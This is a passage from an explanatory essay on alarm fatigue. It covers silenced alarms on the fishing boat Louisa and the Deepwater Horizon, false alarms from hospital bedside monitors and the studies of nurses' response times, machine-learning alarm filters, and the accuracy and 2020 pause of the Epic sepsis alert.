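The *Louisa*'s crew had some reason to be confident. The earlier flood was in the engine room, and the MAIB's model stayed afloat with that compartment flooded. The crew also had a liferaft, lifejackets and a distress beacon, but the liferaft's cylinder had been empty for more than four years without anybody noticing. A crew that silences an alarm because it has other protection needs to know that protection works, and the *Louisa*'s crew had no easy way to check.

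Lost sleep is also dangerous, which strengthens the case for disabling the sounder. The MAIB blamed the crew's exhaustion for the state in which they left the boat's machinery. If one broken night adds even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal mistake the next day, our 30-year-old loses an expected 2.3 hours of waking life, several times more than the lost sleep itself. The break-even point then moves from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 40. This danger is a better reason to get rid of the meltwater than to disconnect the sounder, but the man in the bunk can disconnect the sounder immediately.

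Few people would do this calculation in the middle of the night. The loss of half an hour's sleep is certain, while the chance of a flood that night is 1 in 2,000. Most crews also wouldn't learn from experience that disabling the sounder was a mistake. With 250 nights at sea a year, about 88% of them would get through the first year without a flood. They would sleep better, and each night without a flood would seem to confirm their decision.

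### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working on for BP, about 40 miles off Louisiana. The gas exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The rig had a general alarm to call everybody to emergency stations. Three months after the explosion, Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that this alarm had been deliberately set to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., according to Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill*. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* adds that it had been inhibited for a year. Williams was suing Transocean, which owned the rig.

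Many things on the rig could set off false alarms. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the shipping news site gCaptain, mentions smoke in the welding shop and steam from showers. A former crew member recalled in the forum thread *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'* that moving a piece of drilling equipment set off a gas sensor near the engines' air intakes.

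The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that an inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* maintains that the alarm did sound for the two people on watch on the bridge, and that only the automatic responses were off. It also disputes that the purpose was to let people sleep, arguing that the rig didn't need the automatic responses because so many people were monitoring the alarms.

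Transocean made a similar argument. In July 2010 it denied that the setting was an oversight or a convenience. It said that the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were in good condition and not bypassed, and that someone on the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. A year later, *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon* (Dittrick, 2011) reported the company's formal reply to the Coast Guard. Transocean argued that linking the general alarm directly to the detectors would produce repeated false alarms, which would cause injuries and eventually lead people to stop taking the alarm seriously. It also said that Coast Guard rules forbade such a link.

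The argument is sound in principle. If a false alarm wakes half of 126 people for half an hour each, they lose more than 30 hours of sleep in total. If somebody already awake on the bridge can dismiss it in five minutes, the time lost is nearly 400 times smaller. Sending doubtful alarms to a watchkeeper is therefore sensible on a large rig, as long as the watchkeeper wakes everybody when an alarm is real.

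### What happened on the bridge

At about 9:50 p.m. people on the bridge felt a jolt, and gas alarms for the drill floor and a nearby room appeared on the panel. Somebody on the drill floor phoned to report trouble with the well, and the first explosion followed immediately. More gas alarms came in before a second, more violent explosion cut the power.

The rig's procedures required the watchkeeper to sound the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off. The US Coast Guard found that several went off and the crew acknowledged them, but that she did not sound the general alarm until the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. Nobody pressed the emergency shutdown for the engines either, and the watchkeeper knew of no procedure requiring her to. The Coast Guard thought that shutting them down at once might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area,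 but acknowledged that the rig needed its engines to stay in position above the well.

The delay came after the information reached the bridge. Williams believed a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). He may be right, but the general alarm could not have sounded much earlier, because the first gas alarms came so soon before the first explosion. The drilling crew had more warning than the detectors gave, because they had been seeing abnormal pressures in the well since about 9 p.m.

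An earlier general alarm would probably not have saved most of the 11 people who died. All of them were last seen working on or near the drill floor or around the mud pumps, so none needed waking, and the drilling crew knew about the blowout before the bridge did. A few minutes' notice might have helped the men at the pumps or some of the 16 people who were injured, but it might also have sent people to the galley just before the explosion. One crane operator went to his emergency station there and found that the room had collapsed.

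The Coast Guard's summary lists the bypassing of gas alarms among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. Its chapter on the explosions says only that some detectors may have been bypassed or out of order, and attributes no death to an inhibited detector.

### Silencing, bypassing and rerouting

Both crews silenced an alarm but left its detectors working, whereas on Guam the software suppressed nearly all the alerts. So it mattered who could still receive the signal. The *Louisa*'s panel may well have sounded that night in an empty wheelhouse. The Deepwater Horizon's bridge had people on watch, so inhibiting the general alarm there was much easier to defend than disconnecting the *Louisa*'s sounder.

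The rig's crew also bypassed a safeguard that no watchkeeper could easily replace. The control panel for the blowout preventer, which was meant to seal the well, was in a cabin on the drill floor that gas might reach. Pressurized clean air kept gas out of the panel, and if the pressure fell, the power was supposed to cut out automatically before a spark could ignite anything. Opening the panel's doors also cut the power, which the crew then had to restore, so they disabled the cut-off. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had been disabled for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass." The Coast Guard could not establish whether this panel ignited any gas.

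People can also lose track of what they have switched off. In September 2009, auditors working for BP found that the fire and gas panel in the same cabin showed several faults and an override. Together these made the system inoperable, and the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know.

The former crew member described a compromise on another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Millennium. Watchkeepers there had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded automatically. This let them stop a false alarm from waking everybody, but a real one would still wake the crew if the watchkeepers missed it. He remembered false alarms as rare there and said the crew usually had no reason to inhibit alarms. A timer like that would have suited the *Louisa*, where nobody was awake to acknowledge the alarm. It would probably not have helped on the Deepwater Horizon, because the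 crew acknowledged the gas alarms, which would have stopped the timer.

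## Bedside monitors in hospitals

A bedside monitor checks for more than twenty conditions at once, and one nurse may look after several patients. Hospital staff call it *alarm fatigue* when so many alarms are false or unimportant that people stop reacting to them. The term covers both the cry-wolf effect and the strain of a high alarm load.

### How a heartbeat becomes an alarm

Electrodes on the patient's torso pick up the heart's electrical activity, and software detects the sharp spike that marks each beat. The monitor often estimates breathing from the same electrodes, and it measures oxygen in the blood with a light sensor, usually on a finger. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, divide the alarms into three kinds. A parameter alarm starts when a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds.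 At the San Francisco hospital they studied, the standard limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute for heart rate and 90% for oxygen. An arrhythmia alarm starts when the pattern of beats matches a rule, such as no beat for five or six seconds. A technical alarm reports a fault such as a failed sensor. Brushing one's teeth can shake the electrodes enough to produce a signal that looks like a lethal heart rhythm and sets off an alarm. The most serious alarms beep until somebody silences them.

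Alarm limits that may each look reasonable can together produce frequent false alarms. If one limit gives a false alarm in 1% of safe minutes, it gives about 14 in a day of 1,440 minutes. Ten such limits give 144 a day for each patient, so a nurse with two patients hears one every five minutes on average. If the ten limits are independent, each minute has a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of passing without an alarm, and only about one hour in 400 is quiet. In practice, one movement can disturb several signals at once, which bunches the alarms together but doesn't change their total. For a patient's monitor to give only ten false alarms a day, each limit would have to avoid a false alarm in 99.93% of safe minutes.

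A monitor with many alarm limits should not need each one to be highly sensitive. If a patient's decline shows in three signals, and each limit would catch it only 80% of the time, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time, provided their misses are independent. Some dangers show in only one signal, but designers tend to treat every limit as if it were the only protection. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings with a high false-positive rate.

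### A month in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the hospital's five adult intensive care units for the 31 days of March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 1,154,201 were for heart rhythm, 612,927 were for measurements outside their limits and 791,632 were technical. Most of the alarms appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital had restricted sound to those it considered important. There were 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

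Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six audible types. They looked at all seven views of the heart that the electrodes provided and at any available blood pressure and oxygen traces. When pairs of nurse scientists judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 107 | 32% |
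| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 502 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 272 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower version of tachycardia) | 4,361 | 224 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 1,405 | 89% |

(The judges could not classify 15 alarms.)

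The 89% false-alarm rate applies only to these six types, which made up 0.5% of all alarms and 3% of audible ones. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the finding doesn't depend on that patient.

One of the judging rules was slightly circular. If an alarm for asystole or ventricular tachycardia lasted more than a minute and the medical record contained no sign that staff had noticed, the judges could count it as false. A stopped heart would not go unnoticed for long, but the judges might have counted a spell of tachycardia that ended by itself as false because everybody had ignored it. Drew and colleagues did not judge the periods when no alarm sounded, so their figures give the monitors' PPV but not their hit rate.

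Many of the false alarms occurred because the software did not use all seven views, a problem that a different threshold would not have fixed. In 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one view. Using all seven would raise d′.

### Correct alarms that need no action

A perfectly accurate monitor would still sound too often. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Although 13% of the tachycardia alarms were true, only 0.3% were for episodes that needed treatment.

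Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured how often each kind of alarm at a children's hospital in Philadelphia was *valid* and how often it was *actionable*. An alarm is valid if it correctly reports the patient's condition, and actionable if it is valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. Heart-rate alarms there were valid 95% of the time and actionable 1% of the time. On an ordinary ward, 39% of all alarms were valid and 1% were actionable.

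Some alarms were meant to prompt a treatment that doctors no longer give. The most common alarms in San Francisco, with 854,901 in the month, were for extra heartbeats. In the 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and had nurses treat them with drugs. A large trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients who got the drugs than among those who got a placebo. Doctors then stopped treating the beats, but the monitors continued to report them.

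Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from under 1% to 36% in 24 observational studies. The studies counted different things. The 36% comes from a study of oxygen alarms alone on an adult ward, while Drew and colleagues' 0.3% covers only one heart rhythm and uses a strict standard for treatment. Often one person decided which alarms were actionable, and nobody checked whether their decisions were consistent. Alarm counts also depend on which patients are included. An earlier database had only 48 alarms per bed per day, probably because it included only patients with a pressure sensor in an artery, who are usually sedated and so move less.

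The 13% and 1% in Philadelphia suggest that the base rate also matters, because the same team applied the same definitions to sicker and less sick children in one hospital. Across the review, however, adult wards had higher figures than adult intensive care units, so differences in method can outweigh differences in how ill the patients are.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues put up to six small cameras in each patient's room and filmed for 210 hours, covering 36 nurses and 40 patients. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. Then they compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

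| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

Responses were significantly slower after more non-actionable alarms, both in intensive care and on the ward. In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long in the group with the most preceding non-actionable alarms, though that group contains only 27 responses. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became slower, and some took over an hour.

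The sample was too small to adjust for anything else, and a larger study by the same group did not confirm the result. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable. After adjusting for several other factors, the researchers found no effect of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours on response time. This casts doubt on the earlier result for the ward, but not on the one for intensive care, which they did not study again.

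Other circumstances made a large difference:

| Circumstance | Typical response | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| Nurse has only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min (more than two patients) |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Patient has had an earlier alarm that needed action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

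Bonafide and colleagues think nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to mean a threat to life. This would be close to the decision rule for answering alarms, because the nurse would be estimating each alarm's PPV from its type, the patient's history and whether a parent is there to call for help. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and presents this as evidence of skill. It probably is, but the average comes from at most 50 alarms. A nurse who arrives quickly is also more likely to find the problem still happening and treat it, which makes the alarm count as actionable.

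Films of ordinary work can't establish why a nurse was slow. A nurse who knows that a child keeps kicking off the oxygen sensor has a good reason to finish another task first, which is different from being numb to alarms. Slow responses can also cause false alarms, because a loose sensor keeps producing them until somebody fixes it. Paine and colleagues describe one other study of the question, on an adult ward, where nurses took about 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to reach the rest. The number of false alarms made no difference there, which suggests that alarm load slowed the nurses, rather than PPV. None of these studies had enough real emergencies to show whether slow responses harmed anyone.

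### Alarms turned off, and the deaths that followed

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, drew on 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died and 13 suffered permanent loss of function. In 36 of the incidents, somebody had inappropriately turned alarm signals off. In 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, and in 21 the settings were wrong. Some incidents had more than one of these causes. The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010.

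One of the cases was a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose and his oxygen fell, and both set off alarms, but staff came only after about an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later. Drew and colleagues describe another death in 2010, after several slow-heartbeat alarms that nobody working on the unit could remember hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

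These numbers can't give a rate, because most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary and covers a small share of incidents, and nobody counted the patients whose alarms staff turned off without any harm. The reports do show that hospital staff switch alarms off, as operators do on ships and in radar rooms. More recently, *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reported observations of nurses turning alarms off, or moving the limits to very high or low values, to reduce the beeping. A monitor with such limits hardly ever sounds, but it still appears to protect the patient.

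Training may not greatly change how nurses respond to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated 61% of alarms without investigating the cause before the researchers introduced a training manual, and 53% afterwards.

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal. From January 2014 hospitals had to treat it as a priority and identify their most important alarms, and from January 2016 they had to have policies for managing them. In January 2026 the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) replaced the old list of goals but kept alarm safety as a goal. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the change added no requirements. The rules cover hospitals' procedures and set no maximum number of alarms.

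### Wider limits, delays and fresh electrodes

It is easy to reduce the number of alarms, since turning them all off would do it. A useful trial also has to count the emergencies that the quieter monitor missed or caught late. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical remedies, of which only five measured safety. The main results were:

| Remedy | Change in alarms | Did the researchers measure harm or missed events? |
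|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Yes. 6% of patients had truly low oxygen for over a minute, compared with 2% |
| 15-second delay, calculated afterwards from the same trial's data | Similar reduction | In theory only. Staff would learn later of sudden, severe drops |
| Wider limits and new urgency levels on a heart unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | Yes. No increase in adverse events |
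| Several changes at once on a children's ward, including wider limits, delays and daily electrode changes | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | Yes. No missed emergencies |
| Daily electrode changes alone | 46% fewer | No |
| Disposable electrode wires (randomised trial) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals, similar number for interference | Yes. No adverse outcomes |

The oxygen trial is the most informative because it changed one setting, compared randomly chosen groups and measured the harm. With the lower limit, there were 61% fewer alarms, but about four more patients in every hundred went short of oxygen for over a minute. Whether the lower limit is worth using depends on how much harm a minute of low oxygen does, and on whether nurses respond faster when there are fewer alarms.

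Emergencies are rare, so a study with no missed emergencies may not rule out a high miss rate. If a ward had 20 emergencies during a study and missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

Small changes in alarm limits have large effects because many patients' readings are close to those limits. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that raising the upper limit for pulse from 120 to 140 removed 93% of high-pulse alarms, and that a 15-second delay then removed 80% of the remainder. Depending on the configuration, a monitored patient would produce 4, 83 or 321 alarms a day. These counts don't show what the quietest configuration would miss, but Paine and colleagues cite a hospital that gave every patient on a ward an oxygen monitor with wide limits and delays. The monitors sounded four times a day per patient, and emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000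 discharges. Many of those patients presumably had no continuous monitoring before, so the result compares a quiet alarm with no alarm rather than with a noisy one.

A delay works best when the danger lasts much longer than the usual cause of false alarms. By the usual definition, reduced blood flow to the heart changes the electrical trace for at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms for it in San Francisco lasted less than that. A one-minute delay would have removed them without missing anything that met the definition. Delaying alarms is riskier for ventricular tachycardia. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms, nearly all of them for episodes that needed no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed even more, but all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening, and staff would have lost half a minute in each.

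Fresh electrodes should improve the signal without making the alarm less sensitive to danger, so they are less likely to cause misses. But they can only prevent false alarms that come from a poor signal, and just 9% of the false arrhythmia alarms in San Francisco had a poor signal.

### Limits that fit the patient

One San Francisco patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just over the standard alarm limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the high rate, or about 211 an hour. The staff already knew about both conditions. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a text message, but none did.

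Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should detect the repetition and offer to change the limit, then offer to restore it once treatment works. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, propose a related remedy called snoozing, in which the software holds back repeat alarms for a time after the first. They point out that even a true alarm can do more harm than good when it repeats something the staff already know. With either method, a patient could get worse while fewer alarms sound, so a trial would need to count those cases.

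Changing the standard settings for all patients is simpler than adjusting them for each patient, but it may achieve little. After the study, the San Francisco hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which was false 95% of the time and never needed treatment. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, which would be about 1% of the total. Nurses may also lack the authority to adjust limits for a patient. In the Philadelphia hospital, they needed a doctor's order.

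### Machine-learning filters

A filter decides which of the monitor's alarms to pass on. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested one on recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 71% of which were false. It suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. For every 1,000 alarms, it would suppress about 531 false and 4 genuine ones, which would raise the PPV from 29% to about 61% if all the others still sounded.

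Syed and Yasaei measured missed events and tried to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the suppressed alarms would be genuine. Five percent of the 535 suppressed alarms is 27, or about 9% of all the genuine alarms, so the limit is looser than it may seem. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but several may come from the same patient's recording.

Other recent results are harder to interpret. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) reports a simulation in which the best model gave 38% fewer false alarms than simple limits. It detected 84.6% of dangerous episodes and missed about 15%, which few hospitals would accept from their only monitor. In *Veritas-RPM*, Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026) tested a home-monitoring system on 98 invented false alarms, of which it suppressed 84%. The 98 cases included no real emergencies, so a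 system that suppressed every alarm would have scored 100%.

Hospitals already use one such filter, for small heart recorders implanted under the skin. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (2026) followed 445 patients and found that the number of alerts staff had to review fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509, after the filter went live. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, so more than 40% of the drop came from patients' recorders sending fewer alerts. Readers can't tell from these totals whether any of the 1,007 suppressed alerts were genuine.

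Removing false alarms still leaves correct alarms that need no action. In San Francisco, a filter that removed every false ventricular tachycardia alarm would have cut the total from 3,861 to 502, but nurses would still have answered about 40 alarms for each one that required treatment.

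## A hospital sepsis alert that was paused

Hospitals run software that searches patients' records for undiagnosed illnesses. One of the most widely used programs looks for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment improves a patient's chances of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise early, and doctors often can't be certain of it until afterwards.

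Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, calculated from details such as age, test results and medication. Each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears.

### The Michigan test

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation. They looked back at 38,455 stays in the university's own hospital and worked out which patients would have had an alert at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range:

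| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and 18% of patients would have had an alert. Fierce Healthcare reports a hit rate of 33%, a positive predictive value of 12% and a specificity of 83%, so the false-positive rate was 17%.

The PPV follows from the other figures. With a base rate of 6.6% (the unrounded 7%), true alerts go to 0.066 × 0.33, or 2.2% of all patients. False alerts go to 0.934 × 0.17, or 15.9%. The true ones are therefore 2.2 out of every 18.1 alerts, or 12%. If the hit rate and the false-positive rate stayed the same, hospitals with more or less sepsis would get these results:

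| Base rate | Patients with an alert | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 4% |
| 6.6% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |

The number of alerts hardly changes when the PPV changes eightfold, because the model flags patients with sepsis only about twice as often as patients without it, so nurses couldn't tell from the number of alerts whether one in three or one in twenty-five was true.

The alerts would have been useful for even fewer than 12% of the patients who had one, because 660 of the 843 with sepsis received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183. In an average week, about 153 patients would have had an alert, 18 of them would have had sepsis, and doctors would not already have been treating four of those 18 in time. Air traffic controllers have the same problem with conflict alerts, many of which are correct but come after the controller has acted.

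One cause was that the model used signs of doctors' suspicions as evidence. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* explains that an order for antibiotics raised a patient's score, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could set off a sepsis alert.

Epic had reported much better results. A common measure of such models is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic reported 76–83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when doctors intervened, so it was largely testing whether the model could detect sepsis when doctors did.

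### Whether a higher threshold would have helped

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false positives. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's advice that hospitals balance misses against false alarms "for each type of user".

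This is good advice for any alarm, but it would not have raised Michigan's PPV much. The hit rate and false-positive rate there imply a d′ of only about 0.5. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, raising the threshold until 5% of patients without sepsis had an alert, instead of 17%, would have cut the share of all patients with an alert from 18% to between 5% and 6%. But it would also have cut the hit rate from 33% to about 13%, and the PPV would have risen only to about 15%.

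A higher threshold also delays alerts, as Epic acknowledged in a later statement to Becker's Hospital Review.

Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that it would probably have found the 183 whom doctors might have missed. The hospital would have had to check 38 patients for each of the 183. If a check takes ten minutes, that is just over six hours of work to give one patient a chance of earlier treatment for a deadly illness. By the decision rule, this could easily be worthwhile, as long as the hospital has staff to do the checking and one check per patient is enough.

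### The pause in April 2020

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals cancelled routine operations and filled with COVID-19 patients. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had really risen. They took the model's scores from 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, and counted an alert whenever a patient reached a score of 6, up to once a day:

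| Weeks from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because healthier patients had stayed away. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

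These numbers are small compared with those from bedside monitors. A nurse with five patients would have gone from about one sepsis alert every two days to one a day, though repeated alerts for the same patient could have raised that number. The problem was probably the work each alert required when nurses had little time to spare. In the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients were moved to intensive care or died.

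### Did the alerts get worse, or only more numerous?

Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the rise in alerts does not show that the pandemic made the model less accurate. They mention that it might have, through *dataset shift*, where a model performs worse because its patients have changed. But the patients were also sicker, so more of the alerts may have been true. The total number of alerts per patient rose about 2.2 times, and if the number of true alerts per patient rose by the same factor, the PPV stayed the same.

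A higher base rate alone is unlikely to explain the increase. At Michigan's earlier hit rate and false-positive rate, tripling the proportion of patients with sepsis would have raised the proportion with alerts only from 18% to 20%. Very ill patients without sepsis were probably also crossing the threshold more often, which would have lowered the PPV.

Evidence from other hospitals also suggests that the model performs worse when patients are sicker. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for each hospital. The model scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 72% of the time in a hospital where 4%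 of patients had sepsis, but only 54% of the time in one where 12% did.

Assuming the model's scores follow bell curves and the false-positive rate is 17% in both hospitals, the PPV would be about 10% where sepsis was rarer and 14% where it was three times as common. The second figure would have been about 26% if the model had worked equally well in both hospitals. During the pandemic, more sepsis would have raised the PPV and a less accurate model would have lowered it, so the PPV could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

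An accurate alert can also be useless. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. An alert that correctly detects organ damage from a virus may prompt steps that don't help the patient, which makes it a nuisance alarm.

Reviewing patients' records from before and during the surge would show whether the PPV fell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 12% to 8%, reviewers would need about 900 alerts from each period, roughly what the 24 hospitals produced in one day. To test whether short staffing alone could cause the complaints, researchers could study wards that lost nurses to other units but took no COVID-19 patients. If nurses there complained just as much about alerts that were as accurate and frequent as before, short staffing would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also check how many alerts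 nurses were answering before the pause, and whether complaints stopped when staffing recovered. Without such evidence, Michigan's pause shows that an alert can become unwelcome when its load rises and staff are scarce, but not that the nurses had stopped believing it.

The pause may have done some harm. At the rate found in the earlier test, about four patients would have missed a chance of earlier treatment each week without alerts, though the pandemic could have changed that number in either direction. The pause was at least a response to a current problem, and Michigan resumed live alerts with the original model before changing to a new version in November 2024. The altitude warning on Guam was also switched off in what was meant to be a temporary measure, but it was restored only after a crash.

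### How long to wait for an alert to come true

Researchers also have to decide how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as true. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, show how much this matters. They studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023, where the original model showed doctors and nurses a pop-up at a score of 6. The same 7,183 alerts gave very different results depending on the time limit:

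| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| False alerts | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| Sepsis without an alert | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Base rate | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Hit rate | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |

A shorter window lowers the base rate because fewer patients develop sepsis in six hours than in a whole stay. The lower base rate would have reduced the PPV from 31% to about 24% if the hit rate and false-positive rate had stayed the same. The PPV fell much further because the time limit also turned 1,703 true alerts into false ones, which lowered the hit rate and raised the false-positive rate.

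Both columns give a misleading picture of the alert. The six-hour hit rate is too low because Ostermayer and colleagues applied the time limit only to patients with an alert, and counted septic patients without one as misses whenever the sepsis began. The whole-stay PPV overstates how useful the alert was as a warning, since half of the 2,253 true alerts came after the sepsis had started and the median warning time was zero. Ostermayer and colleagues also say that 1,126 alerts came up to six hours before sepsis, but their table gives 550. The higher figure would double the six-hour PPV to about 16%.

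The right window depends on what staff do with the alert. If it puts a patient on a list for closer observation, sepsis two days later can count as a success. If it calls a nurse to the bedside immediately, the nurse will see a patient who looks no different from an hour ago and will probably think the alert was false. In the Michigan test, staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to check eight patients to find one who developed sepsis during the stay. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff who rechecked patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have had to check 109 to find one.

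### The new version

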